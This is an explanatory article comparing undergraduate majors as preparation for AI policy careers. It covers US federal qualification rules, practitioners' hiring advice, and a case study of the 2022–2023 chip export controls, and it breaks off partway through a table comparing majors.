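# Which undergraduate major best prepares students for AI policy careers

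## What is AI policy work, and which jobs require a particular degree?

AI policy work involves making, studying and carrying out government and company decisions about how to build and use artificial intelligence. Many people in the field call it AI governance, and they come from many university subjects. No known study compares the AI policy careers of graduates by major. The available evidence is formal hiring rules, mostly those of the US federal government, along with job adverts and accounts from people who have hired in the field. The hiring rules are the strongest evidence, but they cover only some of the jobs.

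### Kinds of work and employers

Miles Brundage (2024) managed a policy team at OpenAI when he wrote his answers to the career questions he was asked most often. He defines AI policy as the study and practice of "authoritative decision-making" on AI in governments or private organizations, and he divides the work into research, implementation and engagement. Research includes academic work on how to design international institutions for governing AI. Implementation includes the work of a "trust and safety" team at an AI company, which deals with harmful uses of the company's products, and that of a civil servant who turns a new executive order into instructions for an agency. Engagement means dealing with outsiders on an organization's behalf, for instance as a company's contact for legislators or consumer groups. Many jobs combine the three, and trust and safety work usually includes some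 research and engagement.

Staff in congressional offices and committees draft bills and prepare hearings. Federal agencies write rules, test AI systems and decide which advanced chips companies may export. Think tanks and universities publish analysis and proposals. AI companies hire people to write the rules for their models and to deal with governments, and outside auditors check whether the companies' safety claims are accurate. Brundage thinks companies and governments offer the closest look at new systems and the decisions about them, but less freedom to choose topics and publish. Universities and non-profits offer more independence, but less money, computing power and inside information.

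A central office sets the minimum qualifications for most permanent jobs in federal agencies, and for some jobs these include particular college courses. Congressional offices, think tanks and companies set their own.

### Majors and semester hours

A US bachelor's degree normally takes four years. The major is its main subject, which students often choose only after a year or two of varied courses. Some students add a minor, which is a smaller second subject. Some universities also offer a combined major, which covers two subjects in a single degree. Universities count coursework in semester hours. A typical one-semester course counts for three hours, and a full year of study counts for 30.

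Students in England usually apply at 17 or 18 for a degree in one subject or a set combination, such as philosophy, politics and economics. They have much less freedom to change or add a subject later, so they choose earlier and the choice matters more.

### Federal jobs that depend on coursework

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sorts federal white-collar jobs into numbered categories called occupational series, each with its own entry requirements. OPM publishes the general rules in its *General Schedule Qualification Standards*. The General Schedule is the main federal pay scale, and a new graduate with a bachelor's degree typically enters at grade GS-5. Individual agencies can add conditions to OPM's minimum requirements.

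Five job series matter most to someone interested in AI policy because their entry requirements name particular subjects. OPM sets out these requirements in *Economist Series 0110*, *Data Science Series 1560*, *Computer Science Series 1550*, *Foreign Affairs Series 0130* and *International Relations Series 0131*. They are listed below as they stood between February and August 2026, along with two general administrative series for contrast.

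| Series | Qualifying degree | Other ways in |
|---|---|---|
| Economist, 0110 | Economics, including at least 21 semester hours in economics and 3 in statistics, accounting or calculus | Courses equivalent to that major, plus appropriate experience or additional education |
| Data Science, 1560 | Mathematics, statistics, computer science, data science or a field directly related to the position | Courses equivalent to such a major (30 semester hours), plus additional education or appropriate experience |
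| Computer Science, 1550 | Computer science | Any bachelor's degree with 30 semester hours in mathematics, statistics and computer science; at least 15 must be in mathematics and statistics, including differential and integral calculus |
| Foreign Affairs, 0130, and International Relations, 0131 | A major or 24 semester hours in international relations, political science, economics, history, sociology, geography, anthropology, law, statistics or the humanities; or 12 hours in one of these and 12 in statistics or quantitative methods | Related courses plus experience or further education; or four years of appropriate experience |
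| Management and Program Analysis, 0343, and Miscellaneous Administration and Program, 0301 | Any bachelor's degree, at GS-5 | Three years of general experience, at GS-5 |

An economics major therefore meets the subject conditions for three of the five series outright: Economist, Foreign Affairs and International Relations. A political science major meets them for Foreign Affairs and International Relations, and a computer science major meets them for the Computer Science and Data Science series. A computer science major who also takes four courses in political science and four in statistics meets the 12-and-12 condition for the two international series.

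The Computer Science series is more open to other majors than its name suggests. Ten ordinary courses are enough, at least five of them in mathematics and statistics, and a mathematically inclined economics student may have taken half of these already. However, OPM does not accept work experience, even years of programming, in place of the courses. In contrast, for the Foreign Affairs and International Relations series, OPM accepts four years of relevant experience instead of a degree, which can include journalism, teaching, business and military service abroad.

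For economists, experience counts only if it involved using economic principles. OPM accepts individual research assignments that run from planning to a written report, but tells reviewers to take special care with several kinds of work, including "writing or editorial work in economic subjects". A graduate's two years of editing papers on AI and employment at a think tank might therefore not count.

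The Economist series includes jobs at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal regulations. In USAJOBS's *Economist*, a November 2026 advert, the office sought people to check agencies' estimates of the costs and benefits of their rules, at $85,447 to $187,093 a year. The openings concerned finance, tax, education and labor rather than AI, but the office reviews regulations from across the government. The lowest grade was GS-11, which under the OPM general rules requires a doctorate, three years of graduate study or a year of experience at GS-9. The economics requirement applies at every grade, so a student who skips those courses as an undergraduate may find years later that they don't qualify. A later economics degree can fix this, since OPM accepts a "bachelor's or higher degree" in the field.

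### Policy analyst jobs

The federal job title closest to what most students have in mind has no degree requirement of its own. OPM's *Policy Analysis Positions* instead lists knowledge and skills: a relevant subject, microeconomics or macroeconomics, how the executive and legislature make decisions, cost-benefit analysis, regression, and clear writing on short deadlines. OPM tells hiring agencies to judge candidates mainly on relevant academic achievement, experience or both. An economics student will have covered more of that list in class than a computer science student, though anyone can take the courses.

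Policy analysis is not an occupational series, so OPM has agencies apply these criteria together with the standard for whichever series the job belongs to. If an agency classes a policy analyst as an economist, the economics requirement applies in full. If it classes a similar job under Management and Program Analysis, a degree in any field is enough at GS-5. Applicants should check the series number in the advert as well as the job title.

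In the general administrative series, the level of education matters more than the subject. A bachelor's degree qualifies a candidate for GS-5, a year of graduate study or a strong academic record for GS-7, and a master's degree for GS-9, provided the graduate study is relevant to the work. The intelligence series (0132) follows the same pattern.

### A worked example

Suppose a political science major has passed six three-hour economics courses, or 18 semester hours, and has taken no statistics, accounting or calculus. The Economist series requires 21 hours of economics plus 3 in one of those other subjects, so the student is two courses short. A seventh economics course and a statistics course would meet the minimum.

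Taking both courses gives this graduate the required hours, but the degree is still in political science. On a plain reading of OPM's Economist standard, the graduate therefore has to use the second route, which requires the equivalent courses plus "appropriate experience or additional education". OPM doesn't say how much economists need, but its general rules include an example from sociology. Someone with 60 semester hours of college, 24 of them in sociology, and two years of suitable experience qualifies at GS-5. The 60 hours count as half of a four-year education, and the two years of work count as the other half.

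By that count, a graduate with a complete degree of about 120 hours has already met the total, and an agency could treat the rest of the political science degree as the additional education. OPM's general rules also describe the first route as a degree that included a major "or specific course requirements", so the eight courses might be enough by themselves. However, the Economist standard is worded more narrowly, and the personnel specialist who reads the transcript decides. A student who wants to be sure of eligibility should major in economics, alone or as one of two full majors, while one who only wants to keep the possibility open can take the eight courses and expect to need some economic research experience or graduate study as well.

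The extra courses make little difference to the other series. A political science major already meets the requirements for Foreign Affairs and International Relations, and any degree meets those for Management and Program Analysis at GS-5. For Computer Science, the statistics course counts for 3 of the 30 required hours, so the student would still need nine more courses.

### Rules under revision

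These requirements may change before a student starting college now graduates. OPM director Scott Kupor (2026) announced in *Merit Matters* on April 14 that the agency was rewriting all 604 occupational series so that lacking a degree or years of service no longer rules applicants out. He called such credentials "imperfect proxies for merit" and wants agencies to test applicants' skills directly. An applicant for a software developer job, for example, would take a coding test instead of rating themselves an expert.

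The first of OPM's new standards, for Information Technology Management (series 2210), has no degree requirement, an official said in Nextgov/FCW's *OPM cuts degree requirements for government tech jobs in new standards* (2026). The separate Computer Science and Data Science series still had their course requirements in August. The Data Science wording matched OPM's 2021 *Qualifications Standard for Data Science Series, 1560*, and the basic requirements for Foreign Affairs had not changed since June 2024.

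*Modernization and Consolidation of Occupational Series*, an OPM memo by Veronica Hinton (2026), gave September 2027 as the end date for publishing new standards. It also proposed merging 115 little-used series into others. None of those 115 is in the table above, though one of them, International Cooperation, with eight employees, would join International Relations. On November 30, Federal News Network's *OPM launches first cycle of governmentwide job series review* (2026) reported the start of a review that will eventually cover more than 600 series.

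There are reasons to doubt that the work will finish on schedule. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Scraps College Degrees for Hundreds of Federal Jobs*, former White House and government personnel officials said that new skills tests are expensive and slow to develop. OPM's *Chance to Compete Act of 2024 Governmentwide Implementation Plan* (2026) sets a target of using competency-based tests for 75% of competitive federal positions in fiscal year 2026 and for all of them in 2028. By the second quarter of fiscal 2026, only 34.3% of job announcements in the main channel for outside applicants included such a test or an off-the-shelf one. Adding a test also does not remove a degree requirement, because an agency can check transcripts first and then test the people who pass.

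Students interested in federal economist or computer science jobs have good reason to meet the current course requirements. If the government drops those requirements, the courses will still help students prepare for a skills test.

### Employers that name no major

Outside the federal series, jobs usually don't formally require a particular major. Congressional offices hire outside the OPM system. Policy fellowships, which are funded placements for a fixed term, are a common way into these offices, as well as into agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Fellowship places people with knowledge of AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in Washington. Its call for the 2027 class, reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, doesn't list a required major. Horizon writes that it values "attitude, abilities, and knowledge more than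 formal credentials" and says it has helped engineers, data scientists, historians, lawyers and doctors into public service.

Horizon does not require previous policy experience, but it expects competitive candidates to show expertise in their chosen technology through coursework, jobs, research projects, policy writing or "deep self-study". It selects fellows using written questions, interviews, references and a short paid work test. Current students and recent graduates can apply as junior fellows, for six months at a base salary of $78,000, but only for think tank placements. Fellows placed in Congress and federal agencies typically have at least three years of relevant work experience or a doctorate. The obstacle for new graduates of any major on this route is therefore their lack of experience.

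Brundage describes hiring at OpenAI in similar terms. His team there included people with backgrounds in political science, law, computer science, economics, philosophy, technology policy, and science and technology studies. He treated a degree as a sign of persistence and skill in some area, but wrote that no formal credential could assure him a candidate would be useful. He relied mainly on interviews and written work. He also advises applicants not to take listed requirements too literally. That advice makes sense for a company or think tank, but not for a federal job series, where an applicant who lacks the required courses can be ruled out before anyone reads a writing sample.

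His list shows that one prominent employer hired people from many subjects. It gives no numbers, so it does not show whether most of the team came from only some of those subjects, or how many applicants from each he turned down. Brundage guessed in 2024 that nobody had looked carefully at the data on the wider AI policy job market.

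## What do career advisers and practitioners recommend?

Without good data on who gets AI policy jobs, students have to rely on advice from people who work in the field or help others enter it. Most of these advisers think internships, contacts and writing samples matter more than a student's major. Some still prefer certain majors, mainly because they leave students more options if their plans change.

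### Subjects that keep options open

80,000 Hours is a career advice non-profit and part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. In its *College advice*, Benjamin Todd (2017) ranks subjects for a student who could do equally well in any of them. Mathematics comes first, followed by economics, computer science, physics and engineering, with political science, chemistry and biology roughly level after that. Todd also likes combining a quantitative major with a minor that demands good writing, such as mathematics with philosophy. He thinks people who can understand quantitative topics and explain them clearly are in demand almost everywhere.

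He argues that because most students don't yet know what career they want, they should build flexible career capital, meaning skills, credentials, contacts and experience that would help in many jobs. Some subjects are better for this than others. Economics graduates can move into the other social sciences more easily than graduates in those subjects can move into economics. People with applied mathematics skills can go into biology, physics, economics, computer science or psychology. High pay is only a rough guide to flexibility, because petroleum engineers earn a lot but their careers depend on one industry.

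Todd also considers how hard a subject is to learn outside university, though he gives this less weight. Statistics and mathematical modeling build on earlier material and take discipline and feedback, so he thinks most people learn them more easily in a course, while they can read history in their spare time later. However, he also thinks good writing is hard to learn alone. That supports his suggestion of a writing-heavy minor, but it also favors majors with a lot of essays.

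The evidence for the ranking is thin. 80,000 Hours calls the advice tentative and says it comes from general knowledge and the experiences of people it has advised, not in-depth research. Its early post *Our advice in three minutes* also claims that it is easier to move from a more quantitative subject to a less quantitative one, and says economics "opens up positions in policy", but gives no figures for the latter.

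Federal hiring rules offer some independent support for economics, which qualifies graduates for more of the relevant job series than political science does. The rules are less favorable to mathematics. OPM does not name it as a subject for the Foreign Affairs series, so a mathematics major would need enough courses in statistics or a social science to qualify.

A bigger limitation is that Todd ranked subjects for careers in general. He credits mathematics with leading to physics and biology, which is of little use to someone already set on AI policy. He also puts personal fit above the ranking. A student who would be mediocre at mathematics but great at political science or philosophy should probably choose the subject they would be great at.

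### Getting a first job in Washington

*Advice for undergraduates interested in US policy* is a more specialized guide. It now appears on Emerging Tech Policy Careers, a free website from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs the Horizon Fellowship. The institute's *Policy Career Guides*, a podcast of readings from the site, lists the institute as the guide's author and February 7, 2025 as the date of its last update. An earlier version drew on the writers' several years of policy work in Washington, background reading and anonymous advice from about 20 policy professionals.

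In that version, they told students to follow their intellectual interests, because policy jobs don't usually require a particular major and interested students work harder. They also recommended that science and engineering students take a few policy classes, such as technology policy or introductory international relations, and that social science students take some technical ones, such as computer science. A useful class lets a student show an interest in policy, practice writing or speaking, produce work to show employers, or learn how government works, so a seminar that assigns policy memos may help more than another theory course in the student's own department.

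The same writers gave much more space to internships. They thought students who are serious about federal policy should do at least one in Washington, ideally in Congress, an agency or a think tank. Nearly all 535 members of Congress take interns, and each office runs its own program. Students who can't get a well-known placement can start with a state legislature or a less famous agency. Many colleges also run a Washington semester, which lets students intern in the fall or spring, when there is less competition.

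Most congressional staff are former interns, according to the Horizon Institute. This shows that internships are a common way into these jobs, but not how much they improve a student's chances, because people who want to work in Congress are also the most likely to apply for internships there.

*Takeaways on US Policy Careers*, a November 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a writer who goes by Mau, summarizes talks by about a dozen policy professionals. Mau concluded that the undergraduate major matters little for most policy jobs, and that internships, connections and learning matter more. The suggested path is a Washington internship during college, a year or two in Congress or a think tank, and then a policy master's or law degree. The first job is the hardest to get, because contacts made there help with the next one. One professional in a technology-heavy policy job had only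 minored in science or engineering.

These are second-hand notes from unrecorded talks. Mau kept the speakers anonymous and warned readers about possible misunderstandings. The speakers had all succeeded in policy, so they could say which backgrounds had not held them back but were less able to say why other applicants failed.

Graduate school may further reduce the importance of the major. 80,000 Hours' *US policy master's degrees* treats a policy master's, in a subject such as public policy or international relations, as the default graduate degree for policy work. Graduate school can be a "career reset", after which employers care less about earlier work in an unrelated field. If they treat earlier study the same way, a student's major will matter most in the first few years after college.

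The exact name of the degree may not matter much either. US Policy Careers, a forum account that publishes guides to this kind of work, told one reader that degree titles matter little in practice. The account was comparing master's degrees in security studies and international relations, but the point probably also applies to similar undergraduate majors, such as public policy and political science.

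One commenter on *Advice for undergraduates interested in US policy* disagreed that the major matters so little. They described their double major in international studies and public policy as perhaps their worst mistake in college, and wished they had added economics or computer science instead. In their experience, employers were bad at judging ability and interest, applicants exaggerated, and some positions were closed to people without a technical background. They therefore thought "legible hard skills", meaning skills an employer can easily recognize, would have helped them more than a second, similar policy degree.

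This is one person's experience, and the commenter admitted to "writing fast and loose", but the comment points to a gap in the case for internships over majors. Students have to get the internship first, when they may have little to show except their courses. Employers can prefer some majors even for jobs that don't require one.

### Writing samples and research experience

The advisers agree most about writing. Brundage, who stressed the variety of degrees on his OpenAI team, calls written work "in some sense the currency of AI policy". He includes technical people, because they have to explain their results and connect them to wider questions. He suggests writing in several formats, from social media posts to journal papers, because short pieces bring feedback sooner. A student can review a book, summarize a conference or comment on a recent paper without having a major new idea.

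In 2024 Brundage thought the field had too few senior researchers who could work independently and mentor others, and many applicants for each junior research job. He had no systematic data, and his advice mostly concerns research. But if he was right, new graduates need more than a good degree to stand out, and a published analysis can help them do so.

The best writing sample depends on the job. Jarom Gordon, a former congressional intern who works at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, wrote in its *Launchpad* in June 2026 that think tanks often expect a policy brief or blog post. For a job in Congress, he thinks a strong letter to a constituent is more useful than a ten-page research paper. Nearly every policy employer likes to see a memo that explains a complex problem and sets out the options. Gordon advises interns to put most of their effort into one or two very good pieces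 and to save copies of their work before they leave.

Gordon also says that an intern who tells people "I'm interested in press assistant roles" is easier to help than one who says only that they want to work in policy. He prefers one-to-one conversations to large networking events, and suggests starting with colleagues in the same office and asking each of them who else to talk to.

Engineers get much the same advice about writing. TechCongress (2025), a program that places people with technical skills in Congress, published a practitioner's advice on how engineers can enter technology policy. The practitioner recommends writing early and often, even if the first memos are rough, because newcomers learn the field's ideas and vocabulary by writing.

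80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* says that research jobs require no single background and ranks earlier research experience, including coursework, internships and independent projects, as the most important qualification. Students can test themselves by writing an analysis, publishing it on a blog and asking people whose judgment they respect for comments. 80,000 Hours suggests that someone who has had no positive feedback and made little progress after about a month should stop working alone and look for a mentor, fellowship or graduate program.

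A student can do all of this in any major, but some majors provide more practice. Political science students write essays for their degree, while computer science students may have to find writing practice elsewhere. Neither group can rely on coursework alone. *Advice for undergraduates interested in US policy* warns that academic and policy writing are very different, and recommends getting feedback from people outside universities.

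### Why the advice differs

Much of the disagreement comes from advisers answering different questions. Todd was advising students who don't know what career they want, Mau was writing about how to enter policy work in Washington, and Brundage was mainly describing research. A first-year student choosing between AI policy and software engineering has good reason to consider Todd's ranking. A third-year political science major applying to congressional offices would gain little from changing majors and would do better to arrange an internship and write a good memo.

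The type of employer matters too. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter* advised that technical expertise counts for more in think tanks and federal agencies than in most congressional jobs. Mau's claim that the degree matters little is therefore more convincing for a general job in Congress than for one evaluating AI models.

80,000 Hours has also changed its recommendations. In the early post, it encouraged people to study computer science, economics or statistics, whatever their plans. By about 2021, it had specific advice on graduate study for AI policy. Its first choice was machine learning, for anyone who could get into a top-ten computer science school. The alternatives were law at Yale or Harvard, international relations for future researchers, and strategic studies for people who wanted to put policies into practice. Later, 80,000 Hours' *Working in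 US AI policy* listed law, policy, international relations and machine learning together, but still emphasized top graduate schools.

The 2026 reviews describe more routes. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, people enter government with relevant degrees, experience in industry or technical research, or earlier work in government and politics. Work that demonstrates knowledge of AI is often more valuable than a general policy background, but the ability to build relationships matters as much as expertise. Of the reviews, 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* states the strongest preference about what to study. It covers policy work that depends on technical expertise, such as designing model tests or chip rules, and treats a quantitative background as the main prerequisite, but a bachelor's degree in computer science is often enough for someone to do useful work.

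The field's growth probably explains part of this change. Around 2021, 80,000 Hours believed that, until recently, it had been very hard to become an AI policy researcher without quickly becoming one of the top 30 or so people in the field. Aiming for elite graduate schools made more sense when there were so few jobs.

80,000 Hours now warns against long prerequisites such as doctorates, especially for people who expect the key decisions about AI in the next few years. A student who started a four-year degree in fall 2026 will graduate in 2030, and a doctorate after that could take until the mid-2030s. This warning counts against long graduate programs more than against any particular major, since most bachelor's degrees take four years. It also gives students a reason to start publishing and meeting people before they graduate.

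These advisers are not independent of one another. 80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in AI policy?* (2026) recommends both Emerging Tech Policy Careers and Brundage's advice, and the undergraduate guide refers readers to 80,000 Hours for help choosing a major. Masley (2025), the director of a Washington effective altruism group, also recommends Emerging Tech Policy Careers in *Additional resources on US policy careers*. Their agreement about internships and writing is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups would be.

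### Grades, time and difficult majors

The main objection to choosing the most flexible major is that it may be difficult, which can lower a student's grades and leave less time for internships. Grades matter most in applications for internships, first jobs and graduate school, when students have little else to show.

*Advice for undergraduates interested in US policy* suggests keeping a grade point average above 3.5, on the US scale where an A is worth 4 points and a B is worth 3. Many top policy schools reported averages of about 3.6 or 3.7 for the students they admitted. Plenty of those students had averages below 3.5, but some made up for it with years of work experience. For top law schools, the guide recommends aiming above 3.8.

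Suppose a student would average 3.7 in a political science degree of 40 equally weighted courses. If they switched to mathematics and got one full letter grade lower in 12 of the 40 courses, their average would fall by 12/40, or 0.3 points, to 3.4. That drop matters for someone applying to graduate school straight from college. But raising a single course from a B to an A adds only 0.025 points, so it is rarely worth giving up an internship or a good writing project for it.

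Todd partly answers the objection. His ranking applies only when other things are equal, and he puts personal fit first, so he would not send this student into mathematics. He also thinks many employers are satisfied with a grade average above 3.0, and that raising acceptable grades to excellent ones often takes time that students could better spend on internships and side projects. He recommends taking fewer classes to make room for these. Students can also intern in the summer, when even a difficult major takes little time.

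Taking fewer classes has limited benefit, because students can drop only optional courses. For a mathematics or computer science student, these may include the policy classes that would help most with AI policy. But 80,000 Hours makes an exception for extra classes that teach skills a student will use, and one or two policy courses would qualify.

The flexibility argument therefore holds for students who can do well in a quantitative major and still have time for an internship, but it doesn't justify accepting much lower grades or giving up the internship. A political science student with a 3.7 average can get some of the same benefit by adding statistics and programming courses. Those courses won't be enough for every path, since economics doctoral programs, for example, look for high grades in advanced mathematics such as real analysis.

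## How much technical knowledge does AI policy work need?

The US chip export controls of October 2022 are an example of a policy that depended on a technical detail. The Commerce Department issued them to keep advanced AI chips out of China, but a month later Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a chip that fell just outside the limits.

### The chip rule and its correction

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, set the limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a license for China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 for computing performance. The score was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A chip that performed 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit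 numbers scored 4,800, as did one that performed 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

The U.S. export controls required a license only for chips that met two conditions, one on computing speed and one on data transfer rate. They covered Nvidia's A100, a data center chip that transfers 600 gigabytes per second. Lee (2022) reported in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* that Nvidia's replacement for Chinese customers, the A800, transfers 400. An industry analyst told her it looked like a repackaged A100. Lowering the transfer rate was enough to avoid the license requirement, however fast the chip could compute.

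The slower rate was a drawback, because training a large AI model takes many chips that constantly exchange results. The same analyst called the A800 a clear downgrade for data centers that use thousands of chips together. But the bureau later concluded that some chips the rule didn't cover were nearly as good for training as the ones it had restricted.

The Bureau of Industry and Security corrected the rule a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new thresholds use total processing performance, a more carefully defined version of the old score, and performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. They no longer include the transfer rate. The strictest controls apply to data center chips with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least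 5.92.

The bureau added density to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to get the same computing power. Suppose a data center chip has a total performance of 2,400 and an area of 400 square millimeters. Its density is 2,400 divided by 400, or 6, so it falls under the strictest controls even though it has only half the performance that the old rule required. If the same performance took 800 square millimeters, the density would be 3 and the chip would face lighter controls. CSET, a Georgetown University think tank on security and emerging technology, explains that density is a rough measure of how advanced a chip is. If the bureau had only lowered the performance limit, the rule would also have covered discontinued data center chips and gaming chips that the government didn't want to control.

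### What the drafters had to know

Someone drafting the first rule had to know that a chip maker can slow a chip's connections without changing the rest of the design. They also had to estimate how much this would slow training, and to define an "operation" so that every company would count it the same way. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security that the industry had no consistent definition, and the bureau agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. Even the corrected rule has a confusing passage in which the bureau tells a commenter that it kept the transfer rate, although the new thresholds don't include it.

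A lawyer or economist who understood what the two numbers measured could have found the gap without a technical degree, by asking which number Nvidia could change more cheaply. Estimating the effect on training is much harder and probably requires experience designing chips or training models on large numbers of them.

80,000 Hours uses this case to argue that governments need more people with technical skills, but the history only partly supports that. The bureau consulted its technical advisory committees before issuing the 2022 rule. It says it had to act quickly because of national security concerns, and that it asked for comments afterwards because it knew the rule might have unintended effects. The drafters may have missed the workaround, in which case more technical staff would have helped. But they may instead have accepted the risk of a workaround to move fast, and then more technical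 staff might not have helped.

Later rules have raised new technical questions. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began reviewing applications to sell some chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. To qualify, a chip must have a total performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, or how fast it can move data to and from its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The November 2026 rule on remote access covers data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Someone had to decide how much computing power is significant, and that person may have worked outside Commerce, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*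 (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule.

### What "technical" covers

Brundage dislikes the label "non-technical" because it is vague and treats a person's skills as fixed. In his breakdown, technical abilities include an intuitive sense of what current AI systems can do, fluency in the jargon, mathematics, coding, knowledge of who is working on what, and an understanding of machine learning research and practice. He considers the first the most important and says it comes from experimenting a lot with different systems.

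A computer science degree teaches mathematics and coding, and often some machine learning. It may not teach what the newest models can do or which organizations are working on a problem, and Brundage notes that some people with technical backgrounds are weak in these areas. A political science student can learn both without changing majors. Brundage also expects diminishing returns in each area, so someone new to an area will usually gain a lot from learning the basics. For coding, his minimum is being able to install software from a command line or use a company's model through its programming interface, plus some familiarity with Python.

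### Three levels of knowledge

The table below sorts AI policy jobs by the technical knowledge they usually need. It simplifies the role descriptions from 80,000 Hours and *Techies Wanted*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that encourages people with technical backgrounds to consider policy. Employers don't use these exact levels, and many jobs fall between two of them.

| What the person can do | Typical roles | Usual preparation |
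|---|---|---|
| Explain training, computing power and model testing to a non-specialist | Most congressional and agency policy jobs, government relations, journalism | A few courses or self-study |
| Read research papers and analyze data | Think tank research, forecasting, work on chip controls, reviewing the results of model tests | Several courses in statistics, programming and machine learning, or similar experience at work |
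| Build model tests or do technical research | Outside testing organizations, AI companies, government testing bodies, research on chips and security | A technical degree or substantial engineering experience; sometimes a graduate degree |

At the first level, a congressional aide should be able to tell a senator why a limit on computing power might miss some dangerous models. *Techies Wanted* includes a second-hand story about an influential policymaker who did not know that fine-tuning (training an existing model further to change its behavior) takes a small fraction of the computing power used in the original training. After learning this, the policymaker reportedly came to support restrictions on openly releasing some models. Nobody needs a degree to learn or explain this fact about fine-tuning. 80,000 Hours says most government AI policy roles need enough fluency to engage seriously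 with the technology, but not the skills of a leading machine learning researcher.

Analysts at the second level have to work with technical details. CSET examined more than 100 chips to work out which ones the 2023 chip rule covered. For each chip, the analysts needed to know its total performance, its area and whether its maker had designed or marketed it for data centers. They couldn't calculate the performance density of some chips because they couldn't find the area. Dividing performance by area is simple, but an analyst has to know which performance figure to use and which parts of the chip count toward its area.

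Several majors can prepare a student for this kind of work. *Techies Wanted* suggests that a bachelor's degree in computer science with a couple of AI classes is probably enough for technical work at a think tank, as is similar knowledge gained elsewhere, such as from a couple of years at a machine learning startup. 80,000 Hours says people in almost any technical governance role should have some programming skill, which can come from a job, a degree, a course or self-study. An economics major who has taken statistics, programming and machine learning could reasonably apply for many of the same jobs, though employers may recognize a computer science degree more quickly.

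The third level includes most of the engineering and research in technical governance. People who build model tests need programming experience and knowledge of how language models work. They also have to turn a vague worry, such as a model speeding up AI research, into something they can measure, so *Techies Wanted* values good experimental design, which it accepts can come from social science as well as computer science. A social scientist who can program may fit some testing teams.

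For some of this work, another technical degree is more useful than computer science. Someone who wants to design ways for chips to report how they are being used may need electrical engineering, computer architecture or cryptography. Protecting a company's models from hackers takes software skills, but other information security work, such as securing its buildings and vetting its staff, often doesn't.

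### Is there a shortage of technical people?

According to 80,000 Hours, people with quantitative backgrounds are "badly undersupplied" in governance, and there are far more open roles than qualified people. It adds that Washington often highly values even a bachelor's degree in computer science. *Techies Wanted* says that many think tanks struggle to find good technical hires. It also says that technical backgrounds are somewhat uncommon among congressional staff, so an aide with one would probably be assigned technology issues, including AI.

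Neither source supports its claim of a shortage with a survey of employers or a count of vacancies and applicants. 80,000 Hours says it investigated the career in depth and spoke to several experts, while *Techies Wanted* relies on impressions and anecdotes. Both also try to persuade technical people to enter the field. Their claims are informed opinions that don't show how large the shortage is or which jobs it affects.

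Experience may matter more than technical skill, which would fit Brundage's impression that there is a shortage of senior researchers but not of junior ones. Both views could be right if few junior applicants have technical skills, but a shortage might not make it easy for a new computer science graduate to get a first job. Better evidence would compare the number of vacancies with the number of qualified applicants, counting new graduates separately from experienced staff.

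Pay could also explain part of the shortage. 80,000 Hours says leading AI companies pay technical staff much more than governments and think tanks do, and that the gap grows with seniority. Plenty of people may have the right skills, but few of them may be willing to accept a policy salary. A technical graduate who is happy to take the lower pay would still benefit from the shortage. Some government jobs also require US citizenship and a security clearance, which further reduces the number of candidates.

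Many policy jobs depend at least as much on other skills as on technical knowledge. Politicians don't have time to become experts on every issue, so they rely on people they trust. 80,000 Hours says that officials often make decisions in informal conversations, and it considers 20 to 30 introductory chats normal for someone entering a new part of the Washington policy world. The undergraduate guide describes coding and data analysis as unnecessary for most policy work, though sometimes essential for think tank research. 80,000 Hours also warns that even in technical governance, some people spend more time writing and talking about technical subjects than building anything.

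AI policy can have a shortage of technical experts even if most of its jobs need little technical skill. A congressional committee might need only one person who can judge whether a company has tested its model properly, but struggle to find one. The rest of the staff need to understand that person's explanation and get a bill passed.

### AI tools and programming skill

AI systems can now write most of the code that a policy analyst is likely to need. Brundage, a practitioner, said in 2024 that AI was rapidly changing the skills each task requires, and partly for that reason he encouraged people to experiment with it. The effect on what policy employers look for is still conjecture, with reasonable arguments in both directions.

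Routine programming skills will probably become less of an advantage for applicants. A political science graduate can ask an AI system to clean a dataset, run a regression and draw a chart, tasks that might once have required a colleague who could code. Some people with first-level knowledge may therefore be able to do some second-level work.

However, someone still has to check the results. Suppose an analyst asks an AI system to classify chips under the 2023 rule. The rule's performance measure is based on a chip's speed on dense matrices (tables of mostly nonzero numbers). Some chips run faster on sparse matrices, which contain many zeros, and their makers may advertise the higher speed. If a data center chip's correct total is 2,400 and the system uses a sparse figure of 4,800, it will put the chip under the strictest controls regardless of its performance density. The code could run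 without errors and still misclassify the chip. An analyst who knows the rule's definition could catch the mistake without being able to write the program.

This suggests that statistics and knowledge of the subject will keep their value better than fluency in a particular programming language. But people often learn to spot errors in code and data by making them, so a student who has never written a program may be bad at checking one. A first programming course is therefore probably still worth taking, but there is less reason to take a fourth or fifth unless the student plans to build model tests or do technical research.

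## How do computer science, economics, political science and combined degrees compare?

A law requiring AI companies to test their most powerful models before release would create work for graduates of all three majors. A computer science graduate could help design the tests and judge whether a good score supports the company's claims. An economics graduate could estimate the cost of testing and how companies might change their behavior to avoid it. A political science graduate could work out which agency should enforce the law and who in Congress is likely to oppose it.

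### What each major teaches

| Major | What AI policy work uses | What it often leaves out | Work it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Programming, computer systems, often machine learning and security | Government, economics, writing for officials | Model testing, chip and security standards, technical advice to Congress or agencies |
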